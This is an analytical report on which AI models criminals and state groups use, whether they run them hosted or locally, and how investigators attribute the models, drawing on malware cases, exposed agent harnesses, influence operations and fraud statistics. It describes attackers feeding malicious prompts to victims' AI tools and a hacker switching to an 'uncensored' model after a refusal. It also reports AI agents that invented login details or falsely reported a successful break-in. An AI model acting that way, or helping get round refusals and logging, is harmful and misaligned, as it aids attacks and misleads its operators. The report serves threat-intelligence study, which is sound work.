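A few malicious programs query a model after they have infected a device. One of them is PROMPTSPY, which gives its operators control of an Android phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the program collects a description of the buttons and text on the screen, adds a goal, and sends both through an API to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's closed models. The model returns an action and a position on the screen, and the program taps or swipes there.

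A program like this needs an address for its requests, an access key and usually the name of a model. Investigators can use the address to identify who receives the requests and the key to find an account, though the account may belong to an innocent customer. They can also see which model was requested, which is normally the one that was used. PROMPTSPY's requests went to Google, which disabled the assets linked to the operation. The operators could remotely replace the keys on infected phones, so a single campaign might appear in Google's records as several accounts.

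HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, also calls Gemini. It requests code, then runs that code in memory to fetch and start a second malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the request would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know its purpose, so Google could have such a request in its logs without recognising it as misuse. Its analysts found many slightly different samples of HONESTCUE, but a single user had submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for viruses, and the analysts suspect that one person or a small group made them. Counting each sample as a separate attack would therefore count one experiment many times.

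An open-weight model is not always run locally, so the type of model is not enough to classify a case. According to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, a summary of findings by the US security company CrowdStrike, the malware LameHug used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to survey infected computers and collect documents. The article links this use to Fancy Bear, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model, but LameHug reached it through Hugging Face, which hosts models as well as offering them for download.

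Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as an experiment in ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so no AI company would have seen its requests.

| Program | Model | Weights | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | Google's service |
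| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Closed | Google's service |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5 | Open | A hosted service, through Hugging Face |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | Open | Locally |

Two of these four programs used closed models. Three used hosted models, and the only one that used a local model was a research project. Four programs are too few to estimate a percentage. Hosted models are also more practical for this kind of malware, because calling one takes only a few lines of code, while a program with its own model needs several gigabytes of weights. The attacker would also have to find a victim whose computer could run the model, or set up a server. Hackers who use AI on their own computers don't have this problem, so they may use local models more often than their malware does.

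Some attackers don't need a key because they use the victim's AI tools. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Wrapped* (2026) describes attackers who fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools to produce unauthorised commands. VPNCentral mentions malicious packages on npm (a library of code that programmers download) that hijacked the Claude and Gemini tools on victims' machines. This is hosted misuse, because Claude and Gemini run on their providers' servers, although VPNCentral calls the tools "local AI instances". The requests would appear under the victim's account.

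Malware that calls a model accounts for only a small part of hackers' use of AI, because most of the help comes earlier. A hacker can ask a chatbot to write or repair a program, and the finished program doesn't need to contact the chatbot again. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT27, a hacking group linked to China, had used Gemini while developing software to manage a network of relay devices, probably to hide the origin of its attacks. Someone who found only the finished software would have no address or API key to trace. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to develop malware, and most of that malware may show no sign that Claude was used.

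### Four groups that left their servers open

Hackers also use agents to carry out whole stages of a break-in, as in the espionage campaign using Claude that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An agent needs a harness, the software that connects a model to tools. The harness sends the model a goal and a summary of the findings so far, runs the command the model sends back, and returns the result. This loop can repeat thousands of times. The harness normally keeps its settings and transcripts on the hacker's machine wherever the model runs, so investigators who find that machine could learn about local models as well as hosted ones.

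In October, CrowdStrike published a report on four such groups, which between May and August had mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. CrowdStrike could see which models they had used because all four had left their infrastructure openly accessible on web servers, according to *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises WIRED's coverage. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simpler ones, and that even those with simpler harnesses got into numerous organisations.

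One group, which worked in Spanish and English, broke into at least 15 organisations and targeted health care in Argentina. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a model listed as DeepSeek Chat. It reached Claude through a proxy service in China, so Anthropic's logs might show the proxy's accounts rather than the group's. The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had less technical skill.

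Four groups make a very small sample. If a fraction *h* of all such groups use at least one hosted model, the chance that four picked at random all do is *h*⁴. When *h* is 50%, this is about 6%. So even if all four used a hosted model, the true fraction could plausibly be not much above half. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days, which suggests that the study left out many others.

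CrowdStrike could examine the four because they had failed to protect their own servers, so they are not a random sample either. People that careless may also be willing to send requests to a company that keeps logs, while a hacker who runs a local model to avoid being watched is probably more careful. That would make hosted models look more common than they are. Scans for open Ollama servers showed that local models can be left exposed too, but a hacker who keeps everything on a home computer has less to expose by accident.

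The groups almost always used older models, so the fact that the best models are closed may not fully explain why hackers choose hosted ones. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.5 in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, so for part of the summer the group that used Opus 4.5 had an open-weight alternative of similar ability. It may have stayed with Claude because Claude's tools were convenient or familiar, or because it had cheap access.

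Cost seems to have been part of the reason. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said that legitimate users also give as much work as possible to older models as costs mount. According to Geller, CrowdStrike thinks the main barrier to larger AI-run campaigns is the token budget rather than engineering difficulty. Hackers with stolen access to a paid account don't have to worry about the budget, so some may use expensive hosted models that they would not otherwise buy.

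Anthropic (2026) similarly found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no misuse of its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models except in one case of illicit distillation. Hackers may not need the strongest models, or may be unable to get past their refusals. Anthropic may also have missed some cases or left them out, since its report covers only selected ones.

### Did DeepSeek run on a hosted service?

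The published accounts name DeepSeek without saying where it ran, so they don't support counting it as a local model. If every open-weight model were counted as local, at least two of CrowdStrike's four groups would appear to have combined hosted and local models. The name "DeepSeek Chat" resembles one that DeepSeek has used in its own API, which hints at a hosted service, but anyone can give a local copy the same name.

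A hacker's settings can be more informative. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign whose operator left five directories open to the internet. The researchers found one directory in July 2026, searched their index for a proxy address it contained, and found 120 matches on five machines. Reused accounts and shared tools helped confirm that the five machines belonged to the same campaign.

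The operator's harness, called SecFlow, could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Its settings listed five options:

| Model named in the settings | Where the requests went | Hosted or local? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba's API | Hosted |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own API | Hosted |
| Claude | The operator's private relay | Hosted, if the model really was Claude |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The operator's private relay | Unknown |
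| DeepSeek V4 Pro, through an interface built for Claude | The operator's private relay | Unknown |

If the labels are right, at least three of the five options (60%) used hosted models, and perhaps all five did. The settings don't show whether the relay passed DeepSeek requests to a commercial service or to a copy on the operator's own hardware. They also don't show how often the operator chose each option. If SecFlow sent 99% of its requests to one of the two unknown options, the 60% figure would be useless for estimating the share of requests that went to hosted models.

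Still, this is direct evidence that a hacker used, or at least prepared to use, DeepSeek's official service. Settings files can also help show whether a model was hosted or local in other cases. If the file contains a commercial provider's address, the model was hosted. If it contains the computer's address for itself, something on the same machine received the request, which could be a local model or a program that forwards requests elsewhere. If investigators published the address type alongside the model name, others could classify the case.

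CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a larger campaign later that autumn, in which a hacking group linked to China also used DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM" (large language model) with ARTEX, an open-source system for running several agents together. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The server that controlled the agents was intermittently open to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from it.

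The word "commercial" suggests that the group paid for DeepSeek as a service, but it could also mean that a company developed the model. Cost is another hint that the group used a hosted service. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion. At the advertised prices in the AI Security Institute's comparison, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates assume a mix of input and output tokens similar to the comparison's, so the real bills could be quite different. But if hosted DeepSeek is anywhere near that cheap, saving money would be a poor reason to buy a server for it.

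Privacy could be a better reason to run models locally, since a group that fears exposure might pay for hardware to keep its targets out of any company's logs. However, hackers linked to China may worry less about a Chinese company's logs than about an American one's, though that is a guess. The Chinese law-enforcement documents that reached OpenAI mentioned locally deployed models, so at least some Chinese operations have had that option.

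### State hackers and Gemini

Google's reports give a different picture of state hackers' preferences. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups backed by China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini. UNC795, a Chinese group, used it several days a week to fix code and do research. APT42, from Iran, used it to find official email addresses, prepare believable approaches to targets and develop tools. UNC2970, from North Korea, collected information on job roles and salaries at defence companies so it could pose as a recruiter. Google's May report adds that APT45, another North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and to test programs that exploited them.

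These examples show that state hackers use hosted American models, including for routine work that a modest local model could probably do, but not how much they use other models. Google found most of this activity in Gemini's records, which would contain nothing from a group that used only DeepSeek or a local model. The reports mention that Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, used "other AI tools" as well as Gemini, and that APT42 used several models, but they give no breakdown of use by model.

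The evidence on Vapor Panda is biased in a different way. CrowdStrike got it from the attackers' own server, so it could include any model the server contacted, but CrowdStrike had access only because the server was exposed. Google would have found Gemini users but missed the group's DeepSeek traffic. Neither approach covers a state group that protects its servers and runs everything locally, which the best-funded groups can most easily afford to do.

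Sometimes investigators identify the agent tool but not the model behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a suspected Chinese group using two such tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Its report describes each tool's role but doesn't identify the model. An analyst should record such a case as unknown, because the tool may not reveal the model. SecFlow's operator, for example, could change models without changing anything else about how the tool worked.

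### Prompt logs from hackers' computers

Programs that connect to a model often save a copy of the conversation on the user's computer. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research arm, published an analysis of such logs from hackers' machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake and that most of the models they used were closed. Some hackers seemed to be using compromised business accounts.

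Because the logs come from the hacker's side, they can reveal other work on the same machine that a company's records would miss. But Talos doesn't give the total number of hackers, logs or requests. It describes the collection only as "a significant corpus" and provides numbers just for individual cases. These aren't enough to calculate the share of misuse that involved hosted models, even within the sample.

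The numbers it does give show how much the choice of unit matters. One Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator had 64 sessions, a bulk-email operator had five, and a Chinese-speaking operator had two very long ones. The Brazilian Portuguese speaker accounts for 90% of these 71 sessions. But the model took more than 4,200 actions in the Chinese speaker's two sessions and more than 500 in the Brazilian Portuguese speaker's 64, so the Chinese speaker accounts for nearly 90% of the actions between those two. If one had used a local model and the other a hosted one, the share of misuse attributed to local models would depend heavily on whether an analyst counted sessions or actions.

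It is also unclear how many cases count as misuse. Some of the people in the logs were looking for software flaws that companies pay outsiders to report. One had a list of approved targets and appeared to be a legitimate researcher. The Brazilian Portuguese speaker may have been doing some authorised consulting, although other parts of the record suggest otherwise. Removing the legitimate users from the sample would change any share calculated from it.

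Logs from locally run models probably had little chance of entering the collection. Talos describes prompt logs as left behind by "cloud-based AI models", and it names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people normally use with hosted models. Other software might store its logs in a different place or format, and a search for those four programs would miss them. The finding that hackers mostly used closed models therefore depends partly on where the researchers looked.

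The sample may still include local models. SecFlow's settings show a program built for Claude sending requests to a model labelled DeepSeek. Similarly, a log in Claude Code's format shows which program the hacker used, but the answers could have come from another model, including one on the same computer. Investigators would have to check the address in the settings, as with malware.

Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, so the hacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work. Talos doesn't say where the second model ran. People usually make uncensored models by altering open-weight ones, but some companies also offer them as hosted services. The campaign might therefore count as entirely hosted or as a mixture of hosted and local.

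The project continued with a second model after the first refused, which is useful evidence about substitution. If the second model ran locally, the refusal moved the misuse out of any company's sight, but if it was hosted, another operator could still have seen the requests. We can't tell from one case how often either happens, and researchers are less likely to write about people who gave up after a refusal, because their logs would be short and dull.

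Finding AI logs beside malicious software also doesn't prove that the AI helped to make it. Talos examined the server of a Turkish-speaking operator who had used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The operator used AI throughout the server, mostly to maintain it and repair programs, but the recovered conversations did not connect the model to the mining software. A count of "AI-assisted attacks" might include this case because the logs and the mining software were found together.

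Transcripts are better evidence of which model an attack used than of what the attack achieved. Anthropic reports that in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. One of SecFlow's agents wrongly reported a success, and other agents kept acting on it even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed. A victim count based on agents' own reports could easily include break-ins that never happened.

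### Services sold to criminals

Criminals also sell AI services to one another, often promising that no mainstream company is involved. The sellers of Xanthorox, for example, advertised it as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial APIs and open-source software that connects models to other tools. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have counted Xanthorox's customers as users of a private model, even though a commercial provider received at least some of their requests.

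Xanthorox seems to be typical of this market. ThreatDown (2026), a security company's report on cybercrime, divides most criminal AI products into wrappers around mainstream models, resold access to legitimate APIs, and scams that provide nothing. It describes models that criminals trained from scratch as "vanishingly rare". Companies such as xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek appeared repeatedly as unwitting suppliers to the shops its researchers mapped.

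The 2024 "Malla" study, an academic survey, found a more mixed supply. It examined 212 malicious services and identified eight underlying models. Some services used public APIs, and others used uncensored models. The market may have changed since then. Neither the 212 services nor ThreatDown's three categories show how many customers each kind of service had, and one popular wrapper could have more users than a hundred obscure services.

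Customers of a service advertised as "self-hosted" would not be local users even if the advertisement were true. It would be more useful to count such services separately, as with nudify apps, because no mainstream AI company would see the requests.

The market is also a biased source of evidence about local use, because someone who can download and run a model has little need to buy access from a criminal. A study of these shops will therefore find people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model, or who want a better model than they can run. It will provide almost no evidence about hackers who download an open-weight model and use it without telling anyone.

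### Talk on criminal forums

Another approach is to count how often people on criminal forums mention each model. These counts are easy to produce, but a mention doesn't show that the poster used the model in an attack. A post that mentions ChatGPT could be a request for help, a complaint about a refusal, a link to a news story or an advertisement for something else.

Counting forum posts can also overstate how many hackers use local models, because hosted services are easy to use, while people running a local model may post to get help with hardware, settings and software. Suppose 90 hackers use hosted models and post about them once each, and ten run local models and post 18 times each while trying to get them working. Two-thirds of the posts (180 of 270) would concern local models, although only a tenth of the hackers used them.

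Counts of forum posts could understate the use of local models as easily as overstate it. ChatGPT is so well known that people often use its name to mean any chatbot, and experienced hackers with a working local system may have no reason to discuss it in public. Two security companies could therefore both count correctly and still reach opposite conclusions because they studied different forums or different kinds of post.

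Product names can also distort the count. Xanthorox is a wrapper, and a customer who praises it may not know which model it runs on. If a program counts Xanthorox as a separate private model, every such post raises the apparent share of private models. To prevent this, someone would first need to trace the product to its supplier, as Google did.

Advertisements can also describe abilities that nobody uses. In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that a tool called AutoGPT was being promoted as a way to create autonomous agents, but the group had seen no evidence of anyone using that ability in an attack. Hackers had already used other agents by then, but the advertisement was not evidence that they had used this one.

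### When only the code remains

Investigators often have only the finished code. The clearest example is an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, which Google attributed to an unidentified AI model other than Gemini. The Python script got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. It worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google helped the software's maker respond to the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

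The script's style and the type of flaw were both evidence that AI was used. Besides the tutorial-style comments and the invented severity score, the script had detailed help menus and neat formatting. The flaw was a logic error in which a programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the software's security check. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers advanced models good at finding such contradictions, while conventional testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling.

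None of this identifies a particular model. Many models learned from similar code and produce similar comments, and people can write tidy Python too. A classifier that matches code to the model that wrote it would need examples from every plausible model, and it could still be wrong if the criminals edited the script.

Other malicious programs contain similar clues. CANFAIL, which Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contains comments describing some of its code as unused filler. LONGSTREAM, used in the same activity, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no apparent purpose. Google concluded that a model had written this material, probably to disguise the harmful parts. A careful programmer can remove these signs by tidying the code, so counts based on style will overrepresent careless users. Such counts also provide little evidence of where the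 model ran.

A company can sometimes help identify the model behind an exploit by ruling out its own. Suppose that, before any search, investigators think there is an 80% chance that the exploit came from one of four equally likely hosted services and a 20% chance that it came from a local model. If one company searches its logs perfectly and finds nothing, the chance that the model was hosted falls to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If all four companies do this and find nothing, the exploit must have come from a local model.

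Real searches are less conclusive because a company may have deleted old logs or promised some customers not to keep them. If each company had only a 50% chance of finding a matching request it had received, failed searches by four companies would reduce the probability that the model was hosted from 80% to 67%.

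## Which models are used in influence operations?

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, usually through fake social media accounts or fake news sites. The operators want an audience, so they publish much of what their models write. An AI company can compare those posts with its logs, and a match shows the text came from its hosted service. Nobody keeps such logs for local models, so the evidence for local use comes from operators' mistakes and statements, and from governments.

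### Matching posts to a company's logs

In February 2026, OpenAI described a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

To make such a match, investigators search public sites for text that the model wrote for a suspicious account, or search the logs for the text of a suspicious post. They then check that the model's answer is older than the post and that the user didn't paste the text in, since people often ask chatbots to translate or polish existing material. Finally, they look for more matches from the same account, because one short comment could match by chance. If six out of seven tweets from one prompt match, it is almost certainly not a coincidence.

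It isn't always clear how generated text reached the public. For example, OpenAI could not confirm how the Rybar user's tweets got to the accounts that posted them. Those accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not written.

Editing makes it harder to match published text to a model's output. Another operation in the same report defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. One of its published articles was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em-dashes, which many readers see as a sign of AI writing. In a third operation, removing them garbled an article on a Ghanaian news site. A search for exact copies would miss both articles, while a looser search would produce more false matches. Rewriting the text with a second model might have left nothing to match.

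A match in a company's logs is better evidence than a fingerprint because it shows where the model ran as well as which model it was. If someone had generated the tweets by running the open-weight gpt-oss on their own computer, a fingerprint might still point to OpenAI, but the text would not be in OpenAI's logs.

A company with complete logs can also rule out its own service as the source of a text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a dubious think tank that Russian users were promoting that August. OpenAI matched social media posts about the institute to ChatGPT, but found that the articles on the institute's website had not come from OpenAI's models.

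OpenAI ruled out its own models as the source of these articles, but that did not mean a rival's model or a local one had written them. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Other material on the site looked like a machine translation from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

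A company can use its logs to confirm or rule out its own service as the source of a post, but the logs alone can't identify another model. Posts it can't match could have come from another hosted service, a local model or a person. Other companies could search their own logs for the same posts, but even if none of them found a match, that wouldn't show whether a local model or a person wrote the posts.

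The result also depends on whether prompts, posts or views are counted. One prompt from the Rybar user led to at least six posts. One post had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. OpenAI thinks this is mostly because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

### Operations that use more than one service

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report all used Claude, because Anthropic found them through their use of it. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published material, including an identical post on X by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa. But it could not tell what share of the Russian outlets' total output had passed through Claude. An exact match shows that a newsroom used a hosted model at least once, but the newsroom may also have used other models.

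In a case involving LKM Company, a French advertising agency, Anthropic traced the shared infrastructure behind about 70 fake news sites to a single operator's account. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages and changed their political positions to suit whoever was paying. The shared infrastructure is good evidence that the same people ran all the sites, but it doesn't establish that Claude wrote every article.

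Operators who need pictures as well as text often have to use a second model. The Bangladeshi producer of fake news who rotated through 29 accounts used a program to get at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts from Claude. Claude couldn't make images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other leading AI models. If each prompt produced one image, Claude wrote 1,800 of the 3,300 finished items. The hosted share would then be about 55% if the image model ran locally and 100% if it was hosted.

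Sometimes the second model is known. The user behind the garbled Ghanaian article, who probably worked from Russia, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini and to alter a picture that appeared to come from Gemini. The picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Both services are hosted, so the case counts as hosted whichever one the user relied on more.

An operator who loses access to one hosted service may move to another. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operator using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. The tip suggests that the same person, or at least the same campaign, had used both companies' services.

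Others switch to models they can run themselves. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen this happen when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Axios' example is the surveillance system in Mali, not an influence operation, and there are no figures for how often either kind of switch happens.

### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

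The most informative case of possible local use came to light because a ChatGPT user asked for help with paperwork. In mid-October 2025, the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

The user already had a six-part plan, which included spreading negative comments about Takaichi, sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every topic in the plan except Inner Mongolia.

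OpenAI had three kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What it contained | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs | The request, the refusal and the later status reports | What the user typed, but not whether it was true |
| Public posts | A hashtag named in the status report, with memes and videos attacking Takaichi | That the campaign very probably went ahead |
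| The user's unconfirmed claims | Trials of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 by teams in the user's province | That local models may have been available to the operators |

The hashtag is the best evidence linking the status report to online posts. It meant "right-wing symbiont" and was awkward Japanese, so unrelated people were unlikely to invent it at the same time. OpenAI found it on several sites from late October, used by accounts created at about that time. A more natural version appeared in November, and one YouTube channel used both versions with the same video. By late November, none of the channel's videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views.

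OpenAI could also check some of the user's claims about earlier operations. The user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, had reported in 2023 that false claims of Jie's death were circulating with mass-produced obituaries and pictures of gravestones. The user also openly reported failures, including that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. The matching news report and the openness about failure make the user more believable in general, but they don't confirm anything about AI models.

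The monthly report that named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 said only that teams had "experimented" with them. YOLOv8, the third model, recognises objects in pictures and can't write posts. Other updates mentioned using AI, mostly locally deployed open-weight models, for monitoring, profiling, translation and content creation. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the three models, though it had previously caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

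Nobody has traced a post about Takaichi to any of these models. An account on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI thinks its models did not make them. They could have come from a local model or another company's image service.

The evidence shows that the campaign continued without ChatGPT's advice, but not that another model replaced ChatGPT. The case therefore doesn't prove that a refusal by a hosted model pushes misuse onto local ones. The user had written most of the plan before asking, and the operation claimed to have hundreds of staff who could have carried it out by hand, so the refusal may have hindered it very little. The user also kept using ChatGPT to edit reports, so a hosted model helped with some of the campaign's paperwork, but the source of the campaign's posts is unknown.

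Other Chinese operators used ChatGPT for the posts themselves. One of the two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The other group's accounts on X seemed to belong to a larger network that was also spreading false claims of a ChatGPT data leak. None of those claims appeared to come from OpenAI's models, though some of the accounts making them had reposted text that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI could therefore establish the source of only some of the network's posts.

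### CopyCop and its own server

The strongest evidence that an influence operation used a local model concerns CopyCop, a Russian network that set up at least 300 fake websites between January and September 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The security company concluded that the network was very likely writing articles with uncensored, self-hosted versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.

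Some articles contained text that a model had evidently written to its operator. One, on a site posing as an American news outlet, said that the model could not visit external websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. This shows the operators used a language model without checking its output, but they could have made the same mistake with a hosted service.

A French television interview showed a program of Dougan's containing a function called "restart_ollama", which is a better clue that he ran models locally. Ollama is software for running models on your own hardware, so someone who only sent requests to a company's API would have no reason to restart it. Recorded Future also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface, at a web address tied to Dougan. That is weaker evidence, because Open WebUI can connect to hosted models as well as local ones.

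At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune them, mentioning an uncensored version of Llama. He later told an interviewer that the network did not rely on commercial APIs. He could have been exaggerating, but his account fits the program shown on television. His remarks also suggest a motive besides avoiding bans, since an operator with the weights can retrain a model to favour one side.

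"Self-hosted" can mean a rented machine, but a US Treasury statement makes that less likely. According to the statement, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation working with the GRU, built a server for its generative AI tools to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block it. Together, this evidence is a good reason to count CopyCop's article-writing as local.

The exact version of the model is less certain. Recorded Future suggested two uncensored versions of Llama, partly because they were the most popular. It also matched them to the January 2023 cutoff date in the leftover text, although it gives the underlying model's real cutoff as March 2023. Recorded Future acknowledges that models often misstate their cutoff when asked, so the date is poor evidence for distinguishing between similar versions.

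The evidence about Llama also covers only part of what CopyCop published. Most of CopyCop's articles were real news stories rewritten by a model, which made the sites look established. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news when Recorded Future checked. The fabricated scandals drew much more attention. Some included deepfake videos, and the evidence doesn't show what made those videos. Counting articles might therefore make CopyCop look almost entirely local, even though the source of its most widely seen material is unknown.

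Recorded Future thinks removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which may be why CopyCop's model left so many stray messages. If so, this local model was easier to notice than a better hosted one would have been. But in June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) had found fewer signs of AI on the network's sites and took this as an attempt to hide the use of AI. Counting sites with leftover text would therefore mostly measure how carefully operators edit.

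### Images from Operation Overload

Investigators outside the AI companies usually have to identify the model behind an image from traces the model leaves in it. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that floods journalists and fact-checkers with false stories. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the third in a series of studies with the research group Reset Tech, counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024.

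Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a 2025 WIRED article, reports that researchers ran some of the campaign's images through SightEngine, a commercial image-analysis tool. The tool gave a 99% likelihood that a number of them came from Flux, an image model made by the German company Black Forest Labs. Some of these images supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris.

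The 99% figure is SightEngine's confidence in its answer, not a measured accuracy. It applies to an unstated number of pictures, not all 600 items. The researchers could not identify many of the campaign's other tools, so Flux may stand out only because SightEngine could recognise it.

Black Forest Labs responded that it builds in safeguards against misuse, including provenance metadata that helps platforms identify AI images. The researchers found no metadata in the images they examined, but metadata is easy to remove, so its absence is weak evidence that the images came from a local copy of the model.

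The attribution doesn't show where Flux ran either, because some versions are open-weight. The researchers thought the campaign was using publicly available image and voice generators, with no sign of custom tools, but such generators can be free to download or free to use on a website. The researchers had no logs to search, as OpenAI did for the Rybar tweets, so an analyst should record the model as Flux and where it ran as unknown.

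### What incident databases record

Databases of AI incidents and political deepfakes depend on the same sources as the individual cases, so they do little to fill the gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news articles. The monitor's entry on CopyCop, *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), names Llama 3 as the model.

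Recorded Future judged it very likely that CopyCop used self-hosted models based on Llama, but the AI-written summary in the OECD's database entry states this as fact. The entry also links Llama to deepfakes, whereas Recorded Future's evidence was about written articles. Someone relying on the database would so classify the videos as made with local models, without any evidence of how the operators made them.

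Many entries probably don't name a tool, because journalists usually learn which one was used only if someone confirms it, as the magician did with the Biden robocall. Counting only the entries that name one would probably overstate the share that used hosted services, since those are easier to confirm.

Double counting is a risk here, as it is with company reports. A database that counted websites could list CopyCop as 300 cases of local misuse, even though all the sites might have used a single server.

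## Which models do fraudsters use?

Fraudsters use AI to write and translate messages, clone voices, change their faces on video calls and forge documents. Unlike some malware, a fraudulent message doesn't contain the address of the model used. Victims may have a chat history, a phone number and a payment receipt without suspecting that AI was involved. Official fraud statistics rely largely on victims' reports, so they are a poor guide to which models fraudsters use.

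### What victims can report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). It breaks these complaints down by type of crime, but not by the model or service used.

| Type of fraud | All complaints | AI-related complaints | Losses in AI-related complaints |
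|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $632 million |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 (2.8%) | $13 million |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $19 million |
| Technical support | 47,794 | 574 (1.2%) | $19 million |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment) | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $30 million |

The FBI's "AI-related" label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It can therefore include people who put money into a fake AI company, even if the fraudster never used a model, and it misses people who fell for messages written by ChatGPT without suspecting it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. It did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet.

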